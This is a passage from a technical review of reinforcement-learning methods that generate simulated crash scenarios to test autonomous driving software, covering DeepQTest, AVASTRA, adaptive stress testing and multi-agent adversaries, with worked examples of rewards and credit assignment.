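The jerk reward caused the fewest collisions, though the difference was not significant on the rainy day, and produced the most varied scenarios. The other two rewards caused similar numbers of collisions. The learner trained on time to collision produced higher jerk than the one trained on jerk. After examining the drives, Lu and colleagues attribute this to collisions, which produced large jerks within a short time. They recommend time to collision overall.

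### Realism rules

In DeepQTest, the simulator replays cloud, rain, fog and wetness from OpenWeather, an online weather database, for a chosen place, date and hour, so the learner does not control the weather. Lu and colleagues selected a rainy day and a clear day in San Francisco, at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

Further rules restrict what the learner can do:

- Cones, pedestrians and ordinary cars must appear at least 8 metres from the tested car and from other objects. School buses and box trucks must appear at least 10 metres away.
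- Traffic lights must go from red to green to yellow and back to red, with 24 seconds of red, 30 of green and 6 of yellow. The timings follow a manual from the US Department of Transportation.
- The learner cannot change the damage to a road while the tested car is on it.

Lu and colleagues based the 8-metre rule on a published safety distance of 5 metres, which they increased after a pilot study to allow for object size and uncertainty in the simulator. The rule stops objects from appearing on top of the car, but it does not guarantee that the car can avoid them. A car going faster than about 38 km/h could not stop before reaching a cone that appeared 8 metres ahead in its lane, even if it braked at 7 m/s² with no reaction time.

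### Twelve models and 20 repetitions

Lu and colleagues trained twelve models, one for each combination of three rewards and four weather settings. Each model trained on 40,000 observed states, or about 33 hours of simulated driving at three seconds per state. They divided the map into road segments of one to two kilometres because long routes made training slow and collisions tended to happen early in a drive. They evaluated each model by running it 20 times on each of DeepCollision's four roads, with Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL.

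DeepQTest compares its models with random choice and with a greedy search that tries every change, rewinds the simulator after each one and then carries out the best. The greedy search uses far more simulation per decision, but it did no better than random choice. The comparison uses $\hat{A}_{12}$, the probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other, with ties counting half. On the number of collisions, DeepQTest with the time-to-collision reward scored 0.784 against random choice and 0.834 against greedy search. DeepQTest crashed the car in 80% of drives. If every drive ended at its first collision, these figures imply a collision rate of about 23% for random choice and 13% for greedy search.

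Greedy search may do badly because some crashes have to be set up in advance. A vehicle that poses no danger in its first three seconds can still block the car's escape route later, but greedy search ignores that later effect. The published pseudocode suggests a more mundane cause. The search starts each decision with action 0 as its best candidate and replaces it only if another action gets a positive reward. In quiet traffic, where every change receives −1, it would choose action 0 repeatedly. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the value of planning ahead than it first appears.

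### DeepQTest against DeepCollision

Lu and colleagues compared DeepQTest with DeepCollision using the time-to-collision reward and the recommended model from DeepCollision's four trained models. They then checked every scenario against their realism rules and additional limits on how fast weather and time of day may change. For example, the rain level may change by at most 20 percentage points within an hour. Each entry below is the number of collision scenarios in 20 drives, and the ranges cover DeepQTest's four weather settings.

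| Road | DeepQTest, all realistic | DeepCollision, realistic | DeepCollision, unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 16–17 | 19 | 23 |
| R2 | 15–17 | 13 | 9 |
| R3 | 13–18 | 2 | 94 |
| R4 | 15–17 | 2 | 145 |

DeepCollision's counts can exceed 20 because its drives continue after a collision, whereas DeepQTest stops at the first one. On R3 and R4, the tested car begins by turning left at a T-junction into another four-lane road, and DeepCollision often placed new obstacles next to the car during the turn.

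DeepQTest has a perfect realism score because its learner cannot break the rules that define "realistic". DeepCollision trained without those rules, and Lu and colleagues did not retrain it with them. DeepQTest still caused a crash in four out of five drives while obeying the rules, which is more informative than its realism score. On R1, DeepCollision found slightly more realistic collisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

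On average, DeepQTest took 10.57 seconds to cause a realistic collision. DeepCollision's averages ranged from 18 seconds on R1 and R2 to 30 on R4. These are simulated seconds within a drive, excluding training. At one decision every three seconds, DeepQTest's typical crash came after three or four changes. In practice, the horizon is much closer to that of a set-up method than to the 200 decisions of an adversary that acts at every step.

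Lu and colleagues also report that DeepQTest used more varied changes. They measure variety by dividing the number of different changes in a drive by the total number of changes. This favours short drives, because a drive that ends after four decisions leaves little chance to repeat a change.

Lu's *Test Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems with Reinforcement Learning* presents RLTester, which shares much of this design, with the same number of changes and a measure based on time to collision.

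### AVASTRA: reading the driving software's errors

Nguyen and colleagues gave AVASTRA information from inside the driving software, Apollo. Of the 19 values in AVASTRA's state, seven describe the surroundings, including the distance and speed of the nearest obstacle. The other twelve come from Apollo and include the error in its estimate of its own position, its largest errors in perceiving nearby objects, and its throttle and brake commands. The learner can then add a vehicle when Apollo's perception of the traffic is wrong. AVASTRA needs access to Apollo's internal data, so it is not a black-box method.

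Using both sets of values produced 15% to 65% more collisions than using either set alone. A learner with only the external values did better than one with only the internal values on the L-shaped junction, but worse at the Tartu crossroad. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a wide, open road has fewer external difficulties, so crashes there depend more on errors in the software.

Of AVASTRA's 45 actions, 13 change the weather or time of day, 30 add vehicles, and two add pedestrians who cross the road. Removing the weather and time actions reduced collisions only from 20.2 to 19.0, while removing the pedestrian actions reduced them to 14.4.

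The program sets a new actor's starting distance by adding a base distance (for example, 12 metres for "near" or 50 for "far"), a few metres for a large vehicle, and an amount that depends on the actor's speed. Faster actors start farther away so that they don't pass the crossing point before the tested car arrives. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this rule with random distances, collisions fell from 18.9 to 9.0, and unavoidable ones, which they count separately, rose from 2.2 to 4.4. The realism rule also made the search more effective, because many randomly placed actors were too far away to affect the tested car.

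AVASTRA's other rules are looser than DeepQTest's. Time of day must move forward, from morning to noon to night, but it can jump from noon to night between two decisions. The weather has no such constraint.

The learner also has no information about barriers between lanes. In one drive it put an oncoming vehicle in the next lane as the tested car prepared to turn, but a median separated the two lanes, so the vehicle was harmless.

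AVASTRA's training did not transfer well to new roads. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it on three roads and tested it on the fourth, the curved boulevard, it produced fewer than five collisions, 68% below the 14.7 it produced after training on all four. Random choice produced 7.0 on the boulevard, and training AVASTRA on the boulevard alone gave 13.4. Testers who want to use such a learner on a new road should therefore expect to train it there.

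### How long to wait between decisions

The interval between decisions has to be long enough for a change to take effect before the learner receives its reward. If the tested car reaches a new pedestrian five seconds after the learner requests one, a four-second interval means that much of the reward for the danger is assigned to the learner's next choice. Q-learning can pass that reward back to the earlier choice, but only after more training. A long interval avoids this problem but leaves fewer decisions. A 60-second drive allows 20 decisions at three-second intervals and only seven at eight-second intervals.

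The best value also depends on the road, and DeepCollision's README gives separate recommendations for different road structures. One likely reason is that the traffic around a car changes faster at a junction than on a straight road, where an added vehicle may stay nearby for much longer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested AVASTRA with three intervals. They recorded a little over one collision at four seconds, 11.8 at six, and about seven at eight. They argue that at four seconds the environment changes too often for the learner to connect causes with effects, and that at eight the feedback comes too late.

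The drop at four seconds looks too large for that explanation alone. The learner caused only a little over one collision, fewer than random choice caused on any of the four roads at the default interval of six seconds, so it may have settled on a bad policy. DeepQTest also did well with an interval of only three seconds. Its learner had a different state and reward, and it could place actors closer to the car, so the actors needed less time to reach the car. AVASTRA's six-second interval is therefore a sensible starting value for a similar system, but not a general rule.

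### What happens after a script starts

Once the simulator has accepted a request, the script controls the actor. Suppose DeepQTest adds a pedestrian who crosses the road at 1.4 metres per second. The pedestrian walks 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, before the learner's next decision. If the tested car brakes after one second, the learner cannot make the pedestrian stop or hurry until its next decision. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres between DeepQTest's decisions and 83 metres between AVASTRA's.

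Even at the next decision, the learner has limited control over the traffic already on the road. AVASTRA's traffic actions all create new actors and cannot redirect existing ones, so the learner has to add something else to respond to the car's braking.

In one AVASTRA drive, the learner added a red box truck as the tested car entered a junction, and the car followed the truck at high speed. The learner then added a green box truck in the left lane, whose script moved it in front of the car. Both trucks stopped at a red light. Apollo failed to brake in time and hit the green one. A learner that sets up everything beforehand could also have specified two trucks, but it would have had to predict that the car would follow the first one so quickly.

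*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* criticizes DeepCollision and MORLOT, another system that changes the environment during the drive, because in both a single central learner decides for all the actors, while real road users act independently. It proposes making each actor an autonomous agent.

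## Steering other road users at every step

If the tested car brakes, a step-level adversary can make another road user respond a fraction of a second later, because it doesn't have to wait for a script.

The learner usually observes relative positions and speeds, and its action is an acceleration, a steering command, or a disturbance such as an error in the car's sensor readings. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) has the tested car follow a vehicle driven by the adversary on a straight highway. The state consists of the tested car's speed, its acceleration, the difference in speed between the two vehicles, and the *time headway*, which is the gap divided by the tested car's speed. The action is the lead vehicle's acceleration for the next 40 milliseconds. A drive lasts up to five minutes, so the horizon $H$ can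 reach 7,500 steps.

The reward arrives at every one of those steps. With a time headway of $t_h$ seconds, it is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\,100\right)$$

so a headway of 2 seconds earns 0.5 per step, and a headway of half a second earns 2.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) gave an earlier adversary a simpler reward. It received 200 points for hitting the tested car, and they subtracted the distance between the two cars. They trained it against two drivers in the racing simulator TORCS. It took an average of 22 seconds to hit one and 51 to hit the other, which they interpret as a difference in resilience. Kuutti and colleagues object that this adversary approached from behind at high speed, which made the collision very hard to avoid, and that it would be at fault in a real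 crash. The longer time may also partly reflect speed, since a faster car is harder to catch.

### One update of an actor-critic learner

Kuutti and colleagues train the lead vehicle with *advantage actor-critic*, or A2C, which uses two neural networks. The policy network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and the program draws the acceleration from it. The critic network estimates $V(s)$, the total discounted reward to expect from state $s$ onwards. After $n$ steps, the program compares what happened with what the critic expected:

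$$A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

This difference is the *advantage*. With $n = 1$ and their discount factor of 0.99, one update might go as follows:

1. The tested car follows at a steady headway of 2 seconds. The critic estimates the value of this state as 50, which is what 0.5 per step would add up to if it continued forever.
2. The policy's mean acceleration is 0, but the program happens to draw −3 m/s², so the lead vehicle brakes.
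3. The simulator moves forward by 40 milliseconds. The headway has barely changed and the reward is still about 0.5. But the gap is now closing, and the critic values the new state at 53.
4. The advantage is $0.5 + 0.99 \times 53 - 50$, or about 3.
5. Because the advantage is positive, the policy's mean shifts from 0 towards −3. The critic also raises its estimate for the old state from 50 towards 53.

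If the critic had also valued the new state at 50, the advantage would have been zero and the braking would have received no credit. An entropy bonus, as in Learning to Collide, keeps the policy sampling different accelerations.

### Which action caused the crash

The *credit assignment* problem is deciding which of many actions deserve the reward. In the example, braking earned credit long before any crash because the critic already assigned a high value to a closing gap. An untrained critic must first learn that the moment before a crash is valuable, then the moment before that, and so on back through the drive.

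Discounting also limits how far back the credit reaches. At 25 steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten seconds away counts for 8% of its value, so the adversary has little incentive to set a trap that far in advance.

*CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) trains an adversary to drive one vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway and rewards it only for a collision. The training uses a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values. When the adversary always started behind the tested car and to its left, it quickly learned to speed up and hit the car from behind. It learned much more slowly when it could start in any of eight positions around the car.

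Kulkarni and colleagues then added smaller rewards based on time to collision, both along the road and across it. With these, the adversary reached a crash rate of 97% against a rule-based driver and 90% against a learned one. But the extra rewards favour a direct approach because they penalize moving away from the tested car, which discourages crashes that require the adversary to open a gap first. Another remedy, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uneventful steps from the training data.

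### Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

Most adversaries search for any crash that earns a high reward, whereas *adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search can nearly always find a crash like this, even against a very good driver, so it helps to know which crashes are more probable.

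The method comes from aviation. Lee and colleagues worked on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The tester first writes a probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of the disturbances $x_t$, such as how pilots fly when they have no warning to follow. The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

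where $T$ is the final step and $E$ is the set of failure states. A reinforcement learner adds up rewards and cannot multiply probabilities, so Lee and colleagues use logarithms:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so maximizing the sum also maximizes the product. They set $\gamma = 1$ because discounting would reduce the penalty for an improbable disturbance late in the run. If the bonus is large enough, the learner first finds a failure and can then improve its score only by making the path to it more likely. The reward does not increase with the severity of the collision.

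If a pedestrian's acceleration follows a Gaussian, a deviation of $m$ standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by $m^2/2$. One sudden movement of five standard deviations lowers it by 12.5, while five movements of one standard deviation each lower it by 2.5 in total, although both change the pedestrian's speed by the same amount. The search should therefore tend to produce pedestrians who speed up gradually rather than ones who suddenly leap forward.

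ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the learner could not observe $s_t$. Lee and colleagues therefore had the learner choose the *seed* of the simulator's random number generator at every step. A seed is a number that determines all the random values drawn afterwards, so the same sequence of seeds always produces the same run and can be used in place of the hidden state.

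The learner is a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. In each run it follows the tree from the root, choosing at each point the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average return so far, $N(s)$ counts visits to the point and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search chose that seed there. The second term favours seeds it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a new point and finishes the run with random seeds. There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the search allows at most $kN^\alpha$ of them at a point with $N$ visits. With the aircraft settings of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, 100 visits allow about 25 seeds.

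Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each. They found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds it took a pilot to respond to the first warning. One pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft.

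When researchers ran about six million random encounters from the same traffic model with a later version of ACAS X, the probability of a near collision was about 1.7 in 10,000, so the 18% figure is not an accident rate. The search may also have missed possible collisions in the other 82 encounters.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that compares two systems by running both with the same seeds and rewarding failures that occur in one but not the other. A developer could use it to look for crashes that an update introduced.

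### Stress testing at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. The tested car approaches a crossing at up to 25 miles per hour. A version of the intelligent driver model controls the car, reacting to the closest pedestrian in the road and ignoring anyone still on the kerb. At each step the learner chooses two numbers for each pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. If the drive ends without a collision, the learner receives a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

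They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. The latter used a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The table gives the number of simulator steps each method needed and the reward of the crash it found. A reward closer to zero means a more likely path.

| Starting position | Tree search, steps | Tree search, reward | Deep learning, steps | Deep learning, reward |
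|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a more likely crash than tree search in all three scenarios, but its speed advantage is less clear than it appears in the table. Koren and colleagues state that it needed less than 1% of the steps tree search did, but with the pedestrian at 4 metres it needed 43%. They also multiplied tree search's average step count by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took an average of about 18,500 steps to find a collision from 4 metres, compared with 800,000 for deep reinforcement learning. From 2 metres, a single tree search took 4.9 million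 steps, about six times as many as deep reinforcement learning.

The reward in this study also differs from the one for aircraft. Koren and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the idea of standard deviations from the mean to several variables. This reverses the earlier preference for gradual movements. A single deviation of five standard deviations now carries a penalty of 1.8, while five deviations of one standard deviation each carry a total penalty of 3.5. The search therefore no longer strictly finds the most likely crash under the Gaussian model.

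The change also puts tree search at a disadvantage. Tree search always left some small errors in the sensor readings, because it could choose only seeds, not the errors themselves. An error of 0.1 standard deviations at each of 100 steps adds up to 9.5 under the new penalty but only 0.5 under the Gaussian log-likelihood. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's rewards without sensor noise and got −71, −15 and −104. Deep reinforcement learning still scored higher, but from 2 metres the difference was small.

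Only the crash from 4 metres revealed a fault in the car. The pedestrian walked almost straight ahead, and the car reacted too late because it did not respond to people until they had stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest extending its sensing range beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian. They propose redefining $E$ to contain only collisions the car is responsible for.

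### A lead vehicle that exploits a following rule

Kuutti and colleagues criticize adaptive stress testing for these pedestrian-caused crashes and for altering what the car observes. Their own adversary cannot change the tested car's sensor readings. Its acceleration is limited to between −6 and 2 m/s², and its speed to a set range. Because it drives in front of the tested car, a collision usually means that the tested car followed badly.

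They tested two neural networks trained to keep a 2-second headway, one by imitating examples of driving and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in an earlier ten-hour test with hand-designed manoeuvres. The imitation network had looked safer in that test because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.11.

The adversary reversed that ranking. Over 50,000 training drives against each network, it caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the reinforcement-learned one. All 16 occurred when the lead vehicle was allowed to reach 35 m/s, above the 30 m/s limit in the networks' own training.

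The crashes happened because the imitation network accelerated to close the gap whenever the headway exceeded 2 seconds, even if the vehicle ahead was already braking. The adversary learned to exploit this. In one training run, it repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the tested car was approaching with high acceleration, then braked as hard as it could. In another, it slowed both vehicles to a low speed, pulled away, waited for the tested car to chase it, and braked. A script could reproduce the braking, but the script would have to time it to the tested car's acceleration.

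Each training run settled on one kind of attack, and different runs found different ones. A tester who trains only one adversary may therefore miss weaknesses, just as a single Gaussian in Learning to Collide may cover only one group of dangerous set-ups.

### A hundred adversaries for a lane change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, base a method on this tendency to get stuck. The tested car tries to move into the left lane within 300 metres and 30 seconds. One learner controls the throttle and brakes of three surrounding vehicles, none of which can steer. Its state consists of nine numbers: the distance and speed of each vehicle, and the tested car's speed, direction and position across the road.

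The learner uses *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), another actor-critic method. Its critic estimates $Q(s,a)$ for a particular action, and the policy shifts its output in the direction that raises this estimate. DDPG usually adds random exploration so that training does not settle on a mediocre strategy. Chen and colleagues omit this exploration and train 100 adversaries from different random starting points. Each adversary may settle on a different strategy, and each strategy may correspond to a different weakness.

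The adversaries' reward is the opposite of the tested car's, plus a penalty for breaking traffic rules:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -r_{\text{car}} + \beta\, r_{\text{rule}}$$

The tested car's reward is 100 for completing the lane change, −50 for a collision and a tenth of its speed at every other step. A rule violation sets $r_{\text{rule}}$ to −50. At $\beta = 1$, other road users who cause a collision by an illegal manoeuvre therefore receive a reward of $50 - 50 = 0$, the same as for keeping the tested car stationary. At $\beta = 0.1$ they receive 45, and the vehicle behind learned to accelerate suddenly into the tested car.

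Chen and colleagues tested a rule-based driver, which changes lanes only when the gap is large enough, and a driver trained by reinforcement learning. Both completed more than 99% of their lane changes in ordinary traffic. Against the adversaries, the learned driver crashed in 90.6% of drives. The rule-based driver completed only 7.1% of its lane changes but avoided a crash in most drives, because it stayed in its lane when other vehicles blocked it, which is often the right response for safety. The two drivers would look similarly bad if judged only by the share of lane changes they completed.

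### Sharing credit between several vehicles

Chen and colleagues give all three vehicles the same reward. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) presents FailMaker-AdvRL, a method that gives each vehicle its own policy and is designed to reward only the vehicles that contributed to a failure. Its critics can use every vehicle's observations and actions during training, but each policy acts only on its own vehicle's observations.

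After a failure, the program reruns the drive with the tested car and one adversary at a time. If the car fails again, that adversary could have caused the failure alone. The program then tries pairs of the remaining adversaries, and larger groups if necessary. With ten adversaries, testing each one alone and then every pair would take up to 55 extra runs, so Wachi recommends keeping the groups small. A rerun is only an approximate test of which adversaries caused the original failure, because the tested car may drive differently when the others are missing.

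The program next divides the credit over time. For the vehicle that contributed most, step $t$ receives the share

$$\frac{g_t}{\sum_{t'} g_{t'}}, \qquad g_t = e^{-\beta d_t}$$

where $d_t$ is its distance from the tested car, and $\beta$ controls how quickly credit falls with distance. With $\beta = 1$ and distances of 3, 2 and 1 metres over three steps, the shares are 9%, 24% and 67%. Other contributors receive credit according to their own distances, and less if they needed help to cause the failure. This solves the problem of a single reward at the end of the drive, but distance is a crude measure of cause. A vehicle that blocks an escape route early and then drives away gets little direct credit for it.

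Each vehicle also earns its own reward for following a reference path and arriving quickly, which it loses if it crashes. The program keeps successful and failed drives in separate memories, so it can draw a large share of its training examples from failures even when they are rare.

Wachi tested the method in the AirSim simulator on a two-lane, one-way road. The tested car follows a path and keeps its distance from the nearest vehicle. The adversaries try to make it crash or arrive very late. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 drives in which the tested car failed.

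| Training method | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Personal reward, plus a reward at the end for failure | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Credit also spread over steps by distance | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| Reruns to identify contributors also added | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Separate memories also added (full method) | 78.1 | 84.5 |

Spreading the credit over steps made the largest difference. The reruns should change very little when there is only one adversary, because no other adversary could have caused the failure, yet the failure rate rose from 42.3% to 65.6% with them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from variation between training runs, and Wachi reports no measure of spread for the failure rates.

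In drives with one adversary, a pure attacker with no personal reward caused failures 98% of the time, but it also crashed 98% of the time. Under the full method, the adversaries failed in only about 3% of drives. In one example, an adversary made the tested car hit a rock without touching anything itself.

The three designs differ mainly in how much of the traffic they control and how they define success:

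| | FailMaker-AdvRL | Lead-vehicle adversary | Lane-change adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | One or two vehicles, each with its own policy | One vehicle in front | Three vehicles with one shared policy |
| State | True state of the traffic | Four numbers | Nine numbers |
| Action | Each vehicle's driving | Acceleration | Throttle or brake for each vehicle |
| Reward | Own progress, plus a share of the credit for a failure | Inverse of the time headway | Opposite of the tested car's reward, with a rule penalty |
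| Learning method | Multi-agent DDPG | A2C | 100 separate runs of DDPG |
| Result | 78% and 85% failures | 11,227 collisions with one network, 16 with the other | 90.6% crashes for the learned driver |

The results in the bottom row cannot be used to rank the methods, because each was tested against different drivers on a different task. All three methods choose which vehicles are adversaries before the drive starts, whereas some later methods choose them during the drive.

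### Adversaries trained in series

More recent work applies step-level control to stronger driving software. In *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested InterFuser and CARLA's built-in BehaviorAgent. InterFuser is a neural network that drives using four cameras and a lidar, and it ranked second on the CARLA leaderboard when they submitted their paper. BehaviorAgent receives exact information about the traffic. The tested car either turned left across oncoming traffic or drove over a pedestrian crossing.

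The adversary controls one actor, setting either a vehicle's throttle and steering or a pedestrian's speed and direction. Cai and colleagues train the adversary with TD3, a version of DDPG that has two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. They add a reward for when the tested car responds improperly under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules.

Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers train 100 adversaries, but one after another. A repository stores the 15 scenarios that differ most from each other, and each new adversary receives a higher reward for a crash that is unlike the stored ones. The program measures this difference by comparing the actors' positions and speeds over time, stretching one recording to fit the other if their lengths differ. When the researchers tested the components separately, the repository increased variety more than the reward for novelty did.

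The stored scenarios were on average about three times as varied as those from the comparison methods, which included Learning to Collide. That comparison favours the new method, because Cai and colleagues' version of Learning to Collide varied only the actors' starting position and kept their direction and movement fixed.

In one left-turn crash, an oncoming vehicle was already swerving to avoid the tested car, but InterFuser kept accelerating at full throttle. It braked only when the other vehicle was on its planned path, and by then it was going too fast to stop. Cai and colleagues conclude that InterFuser cannot anticipate what nearby vehicles will do. They also acknowledge that their method needs separate training for each type of scenario, and that controlling several actors would make training much harder.

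*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains an adversary in a highway simulator, and measures its effect by the drop in the other agents' cumulative reward. This measure needs careful interpretation because, as Chen and colleagues' rule-based driver shows, a car can lose most of its reward by waiting safely behind a blockade.

### The trained adversary is a policy

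Learning to Collide outputs four numbers, which a tester can record and load into a simulator. Training a step-level adversary produces a neural network instead. Kuutti and colleagues' network takes four numbers describing the current state and outputs a probability distribution over the lead vehicle's accelerations. If a tester runs the network against a different car, the lead vehicle will brake at different moments because it is responding to different behaviour.

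These methods generally produce individual crashes as a by-product. Kulkarni and colleagues build a library of crashes by saving the recorded paths of every collision during and after training. The tree search in adaptive stress testing is an exception because it returns a sequence of seeds that replays one particular failure.

It is also hard to tell from inspecting the network what a policy has learned. Chen and colleagues could not usefully group their 100 adversaries by comparing the networks' parameters, so they ran each one and grouped them by the resulting traffic situations.

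A policy can also lose much of its effect when the tested software changes. Kulkarni and colleagues alternately trained the adversary and the tested car for five cycles. The first adversary crashed the original car in 86% of drives, but in 40% after the car had trained against it. By the end, the car had partly forgotten how to handle the four older adversaries, crashing in 58% to 62% of drives against each of them, compared with 20% against the newest.

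Choosing opponents at random from all earlier cycles worked better. The car's average crash rate against the five adversaries trained this way fell from 64% to 38%, and the whole reduction came in the first two cycles. A developer who updates a driving system therefore has reason to keep the old adversaries as well as train a new one.

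## Which failures each approach can express

A search can find a crash only if the values it controls can produce that crash. In *Learning to Collide*, the search controls four values for a cyclist. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, it controls two accelerations for the pedestrian at each of up to 100 steps, or up to 200 values. It also controls the errors in the car's measurements, which add as many as 400 more.

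| Method | What the learner chooses in one drive | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide | Position (two numbers), orientation, trigger distance | 4 numbers |
| DeepQTest, crash after four decisions | One of 142 changes, four times | At most about 400 million sequences |
| Step-level pedestrian, movement only | Two accelerations at each of 100 steps | 200 numbers |
| Step-level pedestrian with sensor errors | Six numbers at each of 100 steps | 600 numbers |

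For their grid search, Ding and colleagues limited the four numbers to 4, 3, 20 and 10 values respectively, which gives 2,400 set-ups. If a tester allowed each of the pedestrian's 200 accelerations only three values (speed up, hold or slow down), there would be about $10^{95}$ possible lists of accelerations.

These counts exaggerate the difference, because many of the lists describe almost the same walk. Changing the acceleration slightly for a fraction of a second hardly alters the pedestrian's path. The larger space also doesn't contain the smaller one. Two of the cyclist's four numbers set where the cyclist starts, but the 200 numbers don't set the pedestrian's starting position, which the researchers fixed by hand.

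### What a small space leaves out

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) warns against assuming that pedestrians cross the road in a straight line. A tester could easily simulate thousands of straight crossings at different speeds, but these would never reveal the failures that might occur when a real pedestrian's path passes through a sensor's blind spot or causes the car to do something unsafe.

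The extra freedom of step-by-step control also produces many crashes that are not useful to a developer. In one crash from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tree search slowed the pedestrian almost to a stop and then turned them sharply into the car. A cyclist in Learning to Collide rides in one direction, so the learner cannot try such a manoeuvre. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that step-level stress testing tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same types of failure. They had to add knowledge about driving to the search before it found a wider range of failures.

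A small configuration space only partly prevents unavoidable collisions, since a cyclist can still set off too late for any car to stop. A Gaussian policy may also cover only one dangerous region, even when the space has just four parameters.

### A pedestrian who stops at the kerb

A simple example shows what four numbers can miss. It rests on these assumptions:

- The car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and covers a strip of road 1.8 metres wide, which is its path.
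- The pedestrian starts 3 metres from the edge of that path and walks straight towards it at 1.5 m/s.
- The trigger distance is the distance along the road from the front of the car to the line on which the pedestrian walks.
- When someone starts walking towards its path, the car begins to brake 0.5 seconds later, at 6 m/s².
- The car pulls away again at 2 m/s² once it has stopped and the pedestrian has stood still for one second.

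The pedestrian needs two seconds to reach the path, and the car covers 20 metres in that time. A trigger distance of 20 metres therefore makes them meet if the car does not brake. But the car does brake, and its stopping distance is

$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 13.3\ \text{m}$$

It stops 6.7 metres short, and the test fails to produce a crash.

Adjusting the trigger distance barely helps. Two seconds after the pedestrian sets off, the car has travelled 13.25 metres and slowed to 1 m/s. The car stops in time if the trigger distance is more than 13.33 metres, and if it is less than 13.25 metres, the front of the car has already passed and the pedestrian can only walk into its side. The car hits the pedestrian only in the eight centimetres between those distances, and then at less than walking pace.

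A pedestrian controlled at every step can do better by stopping. Suppose the kerb is 0.75 metres from the car's path, and the pedestrian again sets off when the car is 20 metres away.

| Time | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sets off | 20 m away, at 10 m/s |
| 0.5 s | Walking | 15 m away, starts to brake |
| 1.5 s | Stops at the kerb | 8 m away, at 4 m/s |
| 2.2 s | Waiting | Stops 6.7 m away |
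| 2.5 s | Waiting | Pulls away |
| 4.6 s | Steps out | 2.3 m away, at 4.2 m/s |
| 5.1 s | Enters the car's path | Hits the pedestrian at 5.2 m/s |

The pedestrian covers the last 0.75 metres in half a second, which equals the car's delay, so the car hits them at about 19 km/h without braking.

Blame for the crash is debatable, but it reveals a specific behaviour the developer can change. The car accelerates past someone at the kerb once that person has stood still for one second. A more cautious car would creep past or wait longer.

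### Getting the same crash from a set-up

A set-up can also produce this crash if its script allows a *second trigger*. The pedestrian walks 2.25 metres, stops, and sets off again when the car is 2.3 metres away. The second trigger cannot fire too early, because the car first stops 6.7 metres away. The script needs two more numbers, the stopping point and the second trigger distance, so specifying the whole crash takes six numbers. The steered pedestrian, at ten steps a second, would have used about 100.

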